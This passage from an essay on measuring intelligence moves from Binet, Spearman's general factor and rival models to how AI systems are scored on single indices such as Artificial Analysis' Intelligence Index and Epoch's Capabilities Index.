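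In 1908 he and Simon had drawn such a limit for twenty adults with intellectual disabilities in Paris hospitals. The most able of them did no better than a normal child of nine or ten. Binet and Simon chose six tests that they thought measured intelligence alone, including arranging weights, defining abstract words, interpreting a picture and finding rhymes. None of the twenty adults passed more than two, whereas a working-class Parisian who passed four counted as normal. Binet and Simon wrote that the scale set up for these adults "a barrier that they could never pass."

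This is hard to reconcile with Binet's later scorn for the word "never." Binet and Simon had good evidence of what these adults could do at the time, but they had not tried to teach them the skills in question. They had left open the possibility of change only for children, who were still developing.

When Binet and Simon wrote of natural intelligence, they meant intelligence as distinct from schooling, though the term can also suggest an inborn quantity. In 1908, for example, they claimed that the tests could "free a beautiful native intelligence from the trammels of the school." An ability that owes little to lessons may still depend on health, upbringing or conversation at home. They also conceded that a child's result mixes intelligence with knowledge and language, so the level could not be a pure measure of anything inborn.

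The case of a twelve-year-old called Dufour shows why the distinction mattered to them. He had grown up in the country among people who could not read, had often been ill, and had attended school for only six months. He was in a class for much younger children, but his mental level was normal for his age. Binet later heard that the boy was catching up quickly, and took this as confirmation of the test result. So although Binet refused to treat a level as permanent, he was willing to treat it as a sign of how well a child would learn once he had the chance. One boy's progress is weak evidence for this, and we can learn little from it about how long a child's standing lasts.

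### Stable ranks and changing levels

Binet died in 1911, long before anyone could follow tested children into old age. In Scotland, on June 1, 1932, 87,498 children, almost every schoolchild born in 1921, took the same intelligence test. Exactly 66 years later, the psychologist Ian Deary and his colleagues gave it again to 101 of them. Their paper, *The Stability of Individual Differences in Mental Ability from Childhood to Old Age* (2000), reports a correlation of 0.63 between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the earlier scores predicted the later ones exactly, and 0 would mean that they were no help in predicting them. The people who were retested varied less in ability than the whole population, and adjusting for this raised the correlation to 0.73.

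This is very stable for a trait measured at 11 and again at 77, but individual scores can still change considerably. With a correlation of 0.73, people who had an IQ of 115 as children would average about 111 in old age, and roughly a third of them would be more than ten points above or below that. Deary, Alison Pattie and John Starr later retested 106 people at the age of 90. In *The Stability of Intelligence From Age 11 to Age 90 Years* (2013), they reported a correlation of 0.54 with the childhood scores, or 0.67 after a similar correction.

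The 77-year-olds also answered more questions correctly than they had at eleven. The correlation can still be high, because a change that everyone shares doesn't affect it. Suppose three children score 30, 40 and 50 points, and years later they score 42, 52 and 62. Each has gained 12 points, but their order and the distances between them are the same, so the correlation is exactly 1. An IQ doesn't show such gains either, because it is normed for age.

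A stable rank also does not show that its cause is inborn. Genes may help keep people in the same order, but so may lasting differences in family, schooling and health. To find out whether intelligence can change, researchers have to study what happens when circumstances change.

Schooling is the obvious case, but comparing people with more and less of it isn't enough, because those who do well on tests tend to stay in school longer. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob dealt with this problem in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), which combined 42 sets of data on more than 600,000 people. They used three kinds of study:

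- Some studies had tested people before they went on to different amounts of schooling, so researchers could compare those who had started with similar scores. Each extra year of schooling went with a gain of about 1.2 IQ points.
- Others used changes in the law that made pupils stay in school longer. Here the gain was about 2.1 points a year.
- The third kind compared children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school, who were nearly the same age but a school year apart. The difference was about 5.2 points.

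These studies have the comparison groups that Binet's special classes lacked, and they support his view that education raises test performance. But the objection he had foreseen remains. Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Deary examined it in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?* (2015), using another group of Scots tested at 11 and again in old age. Their data best fitted the idea that education improves specific skills rather than the general ability that all the tests draw on. So a year of school may raise a person's IQ without raising everything psychologists hope IQ reflects.

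The scores of whole populations have also changed. In *The Mean IQ of Americans* (1984), the political scientist James Flynn collected studies in which the same people had taken an older and a newer intelligence test. They generally scored higher on the older one, because it compared them with an earlier generation that had scored lower. Flynn calculated that Americans had gained nearly 14 IQ points between 1932 and 1978. He later found large gains in other countries, including about 20 points in thirty years among young Dutch men called up for military service. Psychologists now call this rise the Flynn effect.

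A population's genes cannot change enough in thirty years to explain gains this large, so people's surroundings must strongly influence their scores. It is less clear that intelligence rose as much as scores did. Flynn doubted it because he saw no sign that the Netherlands had produced as many geniuses as its scores would imply. In *Flynn Effect and Its Reversal Are Both Environmentally Caused* (2018), Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found that scores among Norwegian conscripts rose and then fell. The same pattern appeared among brothers born in different years, so a change in which families were having children could not explain it.

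Whether a gain in IQ changes a person's rank depends on how much others gain. If one child of average IQ gains three points from an extra year of school and the others gain nothing, the child moves from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. If every child gains three points, their ranks stay the same. Once the test's publisher resets the average to 100, the gain no longer appears in anyone's IQ, although all the children can answer more questions than before.

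## Do the correlations among human mental tests answer Binet?

Binet assumed that his tests had something in common, but he never checked this by correlating the results. Charles Spearman, an English psychologist, had correlated pupils' results in school subjects a year before the first version of Binet's scale appeared. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), he reported that pupils who ranked high in one subject tended to rank high in the others, and also tended to be better at telling musical tones apart. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in nearly every set of mental tests they have tried.

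The correlations among mental tests are the strongest objection to Binet's remark that intellectual qualities cannot be superposed. If all the tests depend on one ability, that ability might be the quantity he thought was missing. They are an even stronger objection to the view people later credited to him, that no single number can summarize intelligence.

### Spearman's schoolboys

Spearman took his main figures from a preparatory school, where he studied 33 pupils. He ranked them by their examinations in four subjects, by their musical ability and by the smallest difference in pitch they could hear. Older boys tend to do better at everything, which could make the subjects correlate for no deeper reason, so he adjusted the school rankings for age. He found these correlations:

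| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Spearman concluded that such different activities correlate only because they all depend, to different degrees, on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)." Psychologists now call this the general factor, or *g*. A correlation allows exceptions, and Spearman noted that the school's best musician was far from the top intellectually.

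This was weak evidence for a law of the mind. The correlations with pitch came from the 22 boys who took music lessons. Spearman also used a formula that raises correlations to allow for measurement error, and it once gave 1.04, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. He averaged this with 0.96 from another method to get 1, and concluded that what the musical abilities shared was identical to what the school subjects shared. He admitted that his law needed much more evidence.

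Deary, Cox and Hill (2021) report in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* that the American psychologist John Carroll reanalyzed more than 400 sets of test results from the twentieth century. The tests correlated positively in every set, including some from researchers who had claimed to find no general factor.

### The one-factor model

Spearman's explanation is easiest to follow if every test has the same scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A person's score on a test is then

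score = loading × *g* + specific part

Here *g* is the person's level on the general factor, on the same scale. The loading is a number, the same for everyone, that measures how strongly scores on the test depend on *g*. The specific part is everything else that affects the score, such as a skill that only this test requires or luck on the day.

The model assumes that the specific parts are unrelated to *g* and to one another, so two tests can correlate only through *g*. On this scale, the correlation between two tests is the average, over many people, of one score times the other. Multiplying the formulas for the two scores gives the product of the loadings times *g*², plus terms that contain a specific part. Those terms average zero and *g*² averages 1, so the correlation is the product of the two loadings.

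Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 on *g*, an arithmetic test 0.7 and a test of repeating digits 0.6. Vocabulary and arithmetic then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, vocabulary and digits at 0.48, and arithmetic and digits at 0.42. The square of a test's loading is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from *g*, which is 64 percent for vocabulary, 49 percent for arithmetic and 36 percent for digits.

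The sum of the three scores correlates with *g* at 0.86, higher than any of the tests alone. So if the one-factor model is right, Binet had good reason to pool his tests, and the pooled result is an estimate of something real.

Most sets of three positive correlations fit some choice of three loadings, so a real check of the model takes at least four tests. If a fourth test has a loading of 0.5, it correlates with the other three at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. There are three ways to split four tests into two pairs, and under the one-factor model the product of the two correlations is the same each time:

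0.56 × 0.30 = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.42 × 0.40 = 0.168

For Spearman's four school subjects, the three products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47. They are close enough to each other to explain why he thought he had found a law.

### Thomson's 10,000 processes

In 1916 the British educational psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that Spearman's pattern could arise without a general factor. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) sets out the later form of his model, in which the mind contains a great many small, independent processes that Thomson called bonds. A person who is strong in one bond is no more likely than anyone else to be strong in another. Each test uses a random selection of bonds, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those bonds.

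Suppose there are 10,000 processes, of which the vocabulary test uses 6,400, the arithmetic test 4,900 and the digit test 3,600. Because the selection is random, the vocabulary test will use about 64 percent of the 4,900 arithmetic processes, or 3,136. The correlation between the two tests is the number of processes they share, divided by the square root of the product of the numbers they use:

3,136 / √(6,400 × 4,900) = 3,136 / 5,600 = 0.56

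The total number of processes cancels out, so the correlation is the square root of the product of the two shares. For vocabulary and digits it is √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48, and for arithmetic and digits √(0.49 × 0.36) = 0.42. These are the same three correlations as before, but no single ability produced them. A fourth test would also pass Spearman's check. In *Measuring mental capacity*, Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013) confirm that the two models can't be distinguished statistically, though they imply very different things about how the brain works.

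Tredoux, who sides with Spearman, objects that Thomson only divided general ability into pieces, since any of his processes can contribute to any test. The objection has some merit. Each person's total across all 10,000 processes correlates with the three tests at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the same as the loadings in Spearman's model. So even if Thomson was right, adding up test results makes sense, and the sum measures how strong a person's processes are overall. But in Thomson's model the total doesn't cause anything. Two people can have the same total from quite different processes, much as two children can both reach a mental level of 7.6 by passing different tests.

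Thomson himself wrote in 1950 that the dispute would disappear if psychologists treated factors as statistical coefficients, perhaps no more real than an average or a cost-of-living index. He dropped the passage from the next edition of his book.

Thomson's model also has problems. It implies that a test with a high loading uses a large part of the mind, but some very narrow tests have high loadings. Brain damage sometimes harms one ability and spares the rest, which is surprising if every test uses processes from all over the mind. Critics add that repeating digits forward and repeating them backward correlate only modestly, while some tests that look unrelated correlate more strongly. This objection is weaker, because tests that look alike need not use the same processes, and repeating digits backward also requires rearranging them.

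### Abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam proposed another explanation, called mutualism, in their 2006 paper *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*. They compare the mind to a lake. Lakes with clear water might also have more kinds of fish and plants, but biologists would not have to assume a general factor of lake quality to explain this, because the parts of a lake affect one another. Mental abilities may also affect one another. For instance, a child with a better short-term memory can develop better strategies, which let the child use that memory more efficiently.

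In their model, each ability grows quickly at first and then levels off. Without help from other abilities, ability *i* would level off at a limit *K*ᵢ, set by things such as the speed and size of the brain systems involved. With help, it ends up at

*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + the sum of *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ over all the other abilities *j*

where *x* is the final level of an ability and *M*ᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They drew the limits independently, with an average of 3, so a high limit for one ability said nothing about a person's other limits.

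When the abilities did not affect one another, they were uncorrelated. When each ability helped every other a little (every *M* was 0.05), the average ability leveled off at about 12 instead of 3, and the correlations were near 0.5. A one-factor model fitted the results well, although the simulation contained no general factor.

The correlations look like those from a general factor, but teaching would have different effects under mutualism. In this simulation, raising the limit of one ability by one unit would raise that ability by 1.14 and each of the other fifteen by 0.19. In Spearman's model, practice that improves only the specific part of arithmetic does not improve vocabulary. Teaching experiments could therefore help decide between the models where correlations cannot. The Scottish finding that education seems to improve specific skills and not general ability fits poorly with strong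 effects of one ability on another, though one group of people is not enough to rule them out.

### A bottleneck in attention

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published process overlap theory in 2016. It resembles Thomson's model but specifies what kinds of processes the tests share. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, explain that most test questions require some processes of attention and control, such as keeping a goal in mind or ignoring distractions, and others specific to one kind of material, such as words or shapes. Many tests use the attention processes, and fewer use any one set of the specific processes, but no single process is necessary for every question.

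A person needs both attention and spatial skill to solve a spatial puzzle, so skill with shapes cannot make up for poor attention. Suppose a child can manage the attention a puzzle demands half the time and the spatial skill 90 percent of the time. He will solve 0.5 × 0.9 = 45 percent of such puzzles, and perfect spatial skill would raise that only to 50 percent. Attention limits results on many tests in this way, so the tests correlate.

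Conway and colleagues concede that the original theory did not explain how these attention processes work. A group of processes that nearly every test relies on is also close to what many people would call a general ability. Researchers still disagree about whether it is one ability or several, and test correlations alone are unlikely to show which.

### General and broad abilities together

Spearman knew by 1904 that his one factor did not explain everything. When he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones, he estimated that 74 percent of what each pair had in common was shared with the other pair, and the remaining 26 percent was specific to Latin or to French.

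In the 1930s the American psychologist Louis Thurstone used groupings of this kind to propose seven separate abilities, among them verbal comprehension, memory and skill with numbers, in place of one general factor. For example, two verbal tests might correlate at 0.7, as might two spatial tests, while each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at 0.4. The one-factor model fails here because it requires the products of these correlations to be equal, and 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 while 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A verbal ability and a spatial ability describe the results much better.

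But the two abilities are correlated, at 0.4 / 0.7 = 0.57, so people with high verbal ability also tend to have high spatial ability. A hierarchical model accounts for this by adding a general factor above the broad abilities. In this example, 40 percent of the variation in each test comes from the general factor, 30 percent from the part of verbal or spatial ability that is independent of it, and 30 percent from the test alone.

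Carroll found this kind of structure in the data he reanalyzed. Psychologists later combined his work with that of Raymond Cattell and John Horn, who had distinguished reasoning about new problems from using acquired knowledge. The resulting Cattell-Horn-Carroll model is now the most common description of human abilities. It has many narrow abilities at the bottom, broad ones such as memory, processing speed and verbal ability in the middle, and the general factor at the top.

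Psychologists still disagree about whether the general factor works through the broad abilities or alongside them, as *Aligning Predictor-Criterion Bandwidths* (2018) explains. We also can't infer the cause of the general factor from the hierarchy. Van der Maas and colleagues produced the same structure in a simulation with no general factor built in, by letting each ability strengthen others in its own group more than those outside it.

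### How much the general factor explains

Deary and colleagues say the general factor usually accounts for about 40 percent of the variation in scores when people of widely differing ability take a varied set of tests. Conway and colleagues give a range of 40 to 60 percent.

The figure depends partly on the method. In *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (2019), a general factor accounted for 40 percent of the variation in one set of tests, while the first principal component accounted for 55 percent. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the tests that captures the most variation, and it also includes some of what is specific to each test. With the loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, for example, *g* accounts for 50 percent of the variation and the first principal component for about 66.

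Stephen Jay Gould argued in *The Mismeasure of Man* that the general factor was a necessary product of the mathematics. Deary and colleagues call this incorrect, since nothing in the method forces tests to correlate positively. But Gould was partly right. Once all the tests correlate positively, each must also correlate positively with the first principal component, as *What Can We Learn from “Not Much More than g”?* (2017) notes. This holds for any such set of results, including those of AI systems, so finding the component adds little to what the correlations already show.

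A general factor of ordinary size also allows many people to have uneven profiles. If two tests correlate at 0.56 and both use the IQ scale, more than a quarter of people will score at least 15 points higher on one than on the other. Some of these gaps will come from measurement error, but many will reflect real strengths and weaknesses.

### Predicting school and work

A single score might still be worth having if it predicts how people will do later, and for school it does this well. Deary and colleagues report correlations of up to 0.8 between intelligence tests at about age 11 and national examinations at 16, though typical figures are lower. With a correlation of 0.8, about 80 of every 100 pupils in the top half on the test would also finish in the top half on the examinations.

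For many years the standard estimate of the correlation between general mental ability and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In 2022 Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that this estimate was much too high.

The estimate fell to 0.31 because researchers removed an excessive correction. When an employer hires only people with high test scores, those hired differ less in ability than the applicants did, which makes the test look less useful than it is. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upward. But they had taken the size of the adjustment from studies that tested applicants and applied it to all the studies. About 80 percent of the studies had tested existing employees, whom employers had rarely chosen by that test, so their correlations needed little or no adjustment.

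In *Revisiting the Design of Selection Systems* (2023), Sackett and colleagues add that the data behind the old figure were at least fifty years old. A review of 113 studies from this century found a correlation of 0.16 before correction and 0.23 after. With a correlation of 0.51, about 67 of every 100 people in the top half on the test would also be in the top half at work. With 0.23, about 57 would be, compared with 50 by guessing. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, averaged 0.42, though results varied widely between studies.

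*Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* (2023) defends the old corrections and denies that the true correlation is much lower than psychologists had thought. Sackett and colleagues still consider mental ability the best available predictor of how well people learn in training, although nobody has rechecked the corrections behind that result.

The lower figures for job performance would probably not have surprised Binet and Simon, who expected will and character to matter a great deal after school. Part of the recent drop may also come from changes in what employers value, since work ratings now often cover teamwork as well as output.

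### Should psychologists keep the single score?

Warne (2025), in *Is Intelligence Too Complex to Summarize with One Number?*, argues that intelligence is a single entity and that one score can summarize it. He has a commercial interest in this view, since the essay appears on the website of Riot IQ, an online intelligence test. He mainly argues that a single mental ability that didn't correlate with the others would refute the general factor, and that nobody has found one in more than a century. In the fifth edition of the Stanford-Binet, the modern descendant of Binet's scale, the ten subtests correlate with one another at 0.46 to 0.69. The correlations vary more in the WISC-V, a widely used children's test, where the lowest is 0.09.

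Warne is right that the correlations are remarkably consistent. But we would also expect positive correlations everywhere if Thomson's model or mutualism were correct, so the lack of exceptions does not show that intelligence is one entity. Warne objects that overlap theories become implausibly complicated, because nearly every task would have to share processes with nearly every other. This counts more against Thomson than against Kovacs and Conway, who expect most of the sharing to come from attention. It does not apply to mutualism, because abilities can help each other develop without being used in the same tasks.

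A better argument for the single score is that it depends little on the choice of tests. Deary and colleagues report that when many people take two different sets of varied tests, the general factors from the two sets correlate highly. Binet meant something close to this when he wrote that it hardly matters what the tests are if there are enough of them.

Kovacs and Conway (2019), in *What Is IQ?*, would keep the IQ score but interpret it as an index of several abilities rather than a measure of one underlying ability. A cost-of-living index is useful even though no single force sets the price of both bread and rent, but someone who spends most of their money on rent still needs the separate prices. Warne accepts something similar in practice, writing that for most people, planning a career or an education on IQ alone is "probably going to be ineffective," because their relative strengths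 matter too.

The correlations therefore give good support to Binet's practice of combining many tests into one result, whatever causes the general factor. They are weaker evidence against his denial that the result was a true measure. Spearman calculated his correlations from the boys' ranks, so he could not have shown that equal steps in rank were equal amounts of intelligence. Later psychologists have mostly correlated test scores instead, which treats every extra point as an equal step without showing that it is one. A general factor can justify placing people in a single order, but Binet had already accepted in 1905 that his scale could do that.

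## How is an AI system's performance reduced to one number?

Binet's 1911 rule added a fifth of a year to a child's level for every extra test the child passed. Evaluators of AI systems also need a rule for how much a solved physics problem should count relative to a repaired program or a correctly remembered fact. Some choose a weight for each benchmark and take the average. Others fit a statistical model to many systems' results and infer a latent capability, an unobserved quantity that would account for each system's scores. A few compare the system with people, as Binet compared a child with other children. Any of these rules will rank systems, but it is harder to get a measure in Binet's strict sense, where one point is the same amount everywhere on the scale.

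### Averaging benchmark scores

The firm Artificial Analysis tests AI models and ranks them by its Intelligence Index, which is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine benchmarks for version 5.0.1, in four categories that each make up a quarter of the total:

| Category | Benchmark | What the system has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | produce documents for long business projects | 15% |
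| | AutomationBench-AA | carry out office workflows across several apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | answer questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode | change the code of open-source projects | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench | complete tasks by typing commands to a computer | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | do the same for scientific research tasks | 15% |
| | CritPt | solve hard physics problems | 10% |
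| General | AA-Omniscience | recall facts (10%) and avoid guessing at unknown ones (5%) | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | answer very hard questions of knowledge and reasoning | 10% |

The firm multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a hallucination rate of 59 percent, which reflects how often it guesses when it does not know a fact. Its score for avoiding guesses is therefore 41, which at a weight of 0.05 adds about two points to its index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index with 65 (O'Shei, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra is second at about 62, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

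The weights given to each benchmark can determine which system ranks higher. Suppose system A scores 90 on a coding benchmark and 50 on a science benchmark, while system B scores 70 and 68. With equal weights, A leads 70 to 69. If coding counts for 40 percent and science for 60, B leads 68.8 to 66. The two systems tie when coding has about 47 percent of the weight. Someone who thinks coding and science matter about equally therefore can't say which system is better without justifying the weights to within a few percentage points.

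Weights don't affect which of two systems ranks higher when one beats the other on every benchmark, but neither of the two current leaders does that. Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead on the physics problems, factual accuracy and HLE-Diamond, while GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead on Terminal-Bench-Science. If the index gave enough weight to scientific research tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra would lead it.

A change in the index can erase a lead even if the systems stay the same. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at the start of September 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Many comparisons put Anthropic's model ahead, 66 to 61. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) points out that these scores came from an outdated version of the index, and that the two models were tied at 53 on the current version at the time. On version 5, GPT-6 Astra scores about 57.

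Artificial Analysis changed its tests in September for good reasons, but a score of 60 no longer means what it used to. The revision removed a science benchmark that the best systems had nearly maxed out, added harder and more realistic tasks, and gave more weight to tests with private questions, which developers cannot prepare for (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on version 4.1 in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 on a different set of tests in November. The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, who republishes the scores, therefore records the date of each set of scores and warns that a difference between versions may come from the tests as well as the models.

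The published weights also do not show how much each task counts. CritPt and HLE-Diamond each make up a tenth of the index, but CritPt has 40 problems and HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, so one CritPt physics problem counts as much as 25 HLE-Diamond questions. A benchmark's influence on the ranking also depends on how far apart the systems' scores are. A benchmark weighted at 15 percent separates two systems by 0.3 points if they score 94 and 96 on it, while one weighted at 5 percent separates them by a full point if they score 30 and 50.

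The firm has to make one more decision for AA-Briefcase, because its result is an Elo rating, which comes from comparing systems' work in pairs, much as chess ratings come from games. To turn this rating into a score, the firm subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. A gain of 100 Elo points therefore adds 5 percentage points to the AA-Briefcase score and 0.75 points to the index. If the firm divided by 1,000 instead, the same gain would add 1.5 points to the index, even though the weight in the table would still be 15 percent.

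Weights are easier to defend when they are chosen for a particular use. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for different professions, with weights based on how often each capability comes up in the work. The finance and accounting index gives 30 percent to carrying out long office tasks and 25 percent to business knowledge. The general index has no such standard, and no fact about intelligence determines what its weights should be. According to the newsletter The Code, version 4.3 gave its four categories 30, 20, 30 and 20 percent. Version 5 weights its four categories equally.

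Most of the index's components are shares of tasks completed, which are based on counts, so a system that solves 40 of 100 problems has solved twice as many as one that solves 20. But adding shares from different benchmarks treats a percentage point in physics as worth a fixed number of percentage points in coding, and only the index's weights determine that number. The index therefore ranks systems by the firm's priorities and does not measure a quantity that exists independently of them.

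### Inferring a capability from the scores

An average works best when every system takes the same tests. Using the same tests for several years is impractical, because the best systems get close to the maximum score on a benchmark soon after its release, and older systems score close to zero on its replacement. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, proposed a way to compare systems that have no useful test in common. Epoch AI uses a version of this method for the Epoch Capabilities Index.

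The method gives each system one number, its capability *C*, and each benchmark two, its difficulty *D* and its slope α. They predict the system's score on the benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. As capability rises, the expected score climbs toward 100 percent along an S-shaped curve. The curve is steep when the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard and shallow when they range from easy to hard.

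Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A system with a capability of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty, so its expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.21 × 4.6)), or about 72 percent. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so the same system should score about 59 percent on it.

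Epoch starts with only the scores and estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together fit them best. This works because some systems have taken both older and newer benchmarks. Suppose an early system scored 50 percent on an easy benchmark and a later system scored 50 percent on a hard one, and neither took the other's test. A third system took both and scored 73 percent on the easy one and 27 percent on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, the third system's capability is ten points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and ten points below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore 20 points more difficult, so the later system's capability is 20 points higher than the early one's.

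The real calculation uses many such links at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports 264 models. Before the calculation, Epoch adjusts multiple-choice benchmarks so that random guessing earns zero, and allows for known mistakes in the questions. Epoch puts the error rate in the main part of the first version of FrontierMath at 43 percent.

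The method comes from educational testing, where it is called item response theory and lets examiners compare students who took different tests. Examiners normally apply it to single questions, but Ho and colleagues applied it to whole benchmarks because results for single questions are often unavailable. They point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the result, even though no system had answered any new question. The choice of benchmarks therefore affects the weights, although nobody sets them by hand. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning.

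The equation also assumes that each system has a single capability across all kinds of tasks. Ho and colleagues write that this is "of course not the case" and that they chose it for simplicity. Epoch AI offers some justification, since systems' rankings on different benchmarks have a median correlation of 0.73, but this doesn't establish how to read the scale.

### What ten points on Epoch's index mean

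The equation depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 50 to every capability and difficulty would not change its predictions. Neither would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. On this scale, Epoch AI puts the original GPT-4, from March 2023, at 126 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at 162.

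Lee reported a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, listed it at 169 on November 11, 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, a record that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched later that month. A score can change like this without any change in the system, because Epoch recalculates the whole scale when it adds new results.

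Each value also has a margin of error. Claude Fable 5 is at 162.5, with a 90 percent interval from 159.3 to 165.8, and Claude Opus 5 is at 161.6, with an interval from 158.9 to 164.7. The 0.9-point gap is therefore weak evidence that Fable 5 is more capable. The uncertainty grows when a system comes close to a perfect score on a benchmark. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a simplified version of Epoch's model to estimate capability from a single result on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A score of 50 percent would imply a capability of 161.6, give or take 0.75, and a score of 95 percent would imply 176, give or take 4.

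A lead of ten points is well outside these margins, but its effect on scores depends on the benchmark and on where the systems are on the scale:

| Benchmark | Expected score at 140 | At 150 | At 160 | At 170 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 25% | 72% | 96% | 99% |
| WeirdML | 39% | 59% | 76% | 88% |

A ten-point difference between two systems has a constant effect only on the odds, which are the expected score divided by what remains up to 100 percent. It multiplies the odds by about eight on ARC-AGI and by a little over two on WeirdML, wherever the two systems are on the scale. The best value has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so ten points also represent between eight and nine months of progress at that rate.

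Epoch AI's index has no natural zero, so a system at 160 is not twice as capable as one at 80. The values look like IQs, and Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test because both are meant to capture something broad. But an IQ of 130 means that a person scores higher than about 98 percent of people of the same age, while a 130 on the index means that a system did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

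A higher index score also does not guarantee a better result on a particular benchmark. In an earlier version of the data, Epoch AI gave two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5 mini, the same score of 144.1, but one solved 10 percent of a set of FrontierMath problems and the other solved 20 percent. An employer cannot tell from the score whether a system can do a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the index.

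Epoch describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This apparent constant unit, which Binet's scale lacked, comes from the equation rather than from the scores. Suppose someone replaced Epoch's values with numbers that double every ten points, so that 130 became 1, 140 became 2, 150 became 4 and 160 became 8. If the equation were rewritten to match, its predictions for every benchmark would be the same, but the step from 150 to 160 would now be twice as large as the step from 140 to 150, instead of equal to it.

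No set of benchmark scores could show which scale has the right steps, so Michell's objection to psychologists' statistical models applies here too. The index still does more than rank systems, because the distances between them can be used to forecast scores, which a ranking alone would not allow. But only the order of the systems would stay the same under every such change of scale.

### Search engines, ConceptNet and children's norms

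Neither the average nor the latent scale shows how an AI system compares with people. Feng Liu, Yong Shi and Ying Liu tried to compare them directly in *Intelligence Quotient and Intelligence Grade of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). In 2014 they gave the same kinds of questions to fifty search engines and to people aged six, twelve and eighteen. The questions included general knowledge, translation, calculation and making up something new. They also tested whether the search engines and people could take in and answer questions in writing, sound and pictures.

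The eighteen-year-olds scored 97, the twelve-year-olds 84.5 and the six-year-olds 55.5. Google scored highest of the search engines, at 26.5. In 2016 it scored 47.3, still below the six-year-olds, and Apple's assistant Siri scored 23.9. News reports and Liu and colleagues called these numbers IQs, but they are points out of about a hundred. On a real IQ scale, average six-year-olds and average eighteen-year-olds would both score 100. These scores are another weighted average, with weights the researchers obtained from experts, and a search engine loses points because it can't speak or draw.

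In *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test for Young Children* (2015), Stellan Ohlsson, Robert Sloan and colleagues tested ConceptNet, a large database of everyday facts, with the verbal part of a Wechsler test for preschoolers. ConceptNet could not process spoken questions, so they wrote short programs to translate them into a form it could use. By the test's norms for children, its total score was average for a four-year-old and below average for children of five to seven.

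ConceptNet's scores varied widely across the parts of the test. It did best on vocabulary and on identifying what two things have in common, and worst on explaining everyday matters and on guessing an object from clues. One set of clues described an animal that lives in Africa, has a mane if it is male, and is a big yellowish-brown cat. ConceptNet's best guesses were dog, farm, creature, home and cat. Ohlsson and colleagues warned that the result did not show that ConceptNet had the verbal abilities of a four-year-old.

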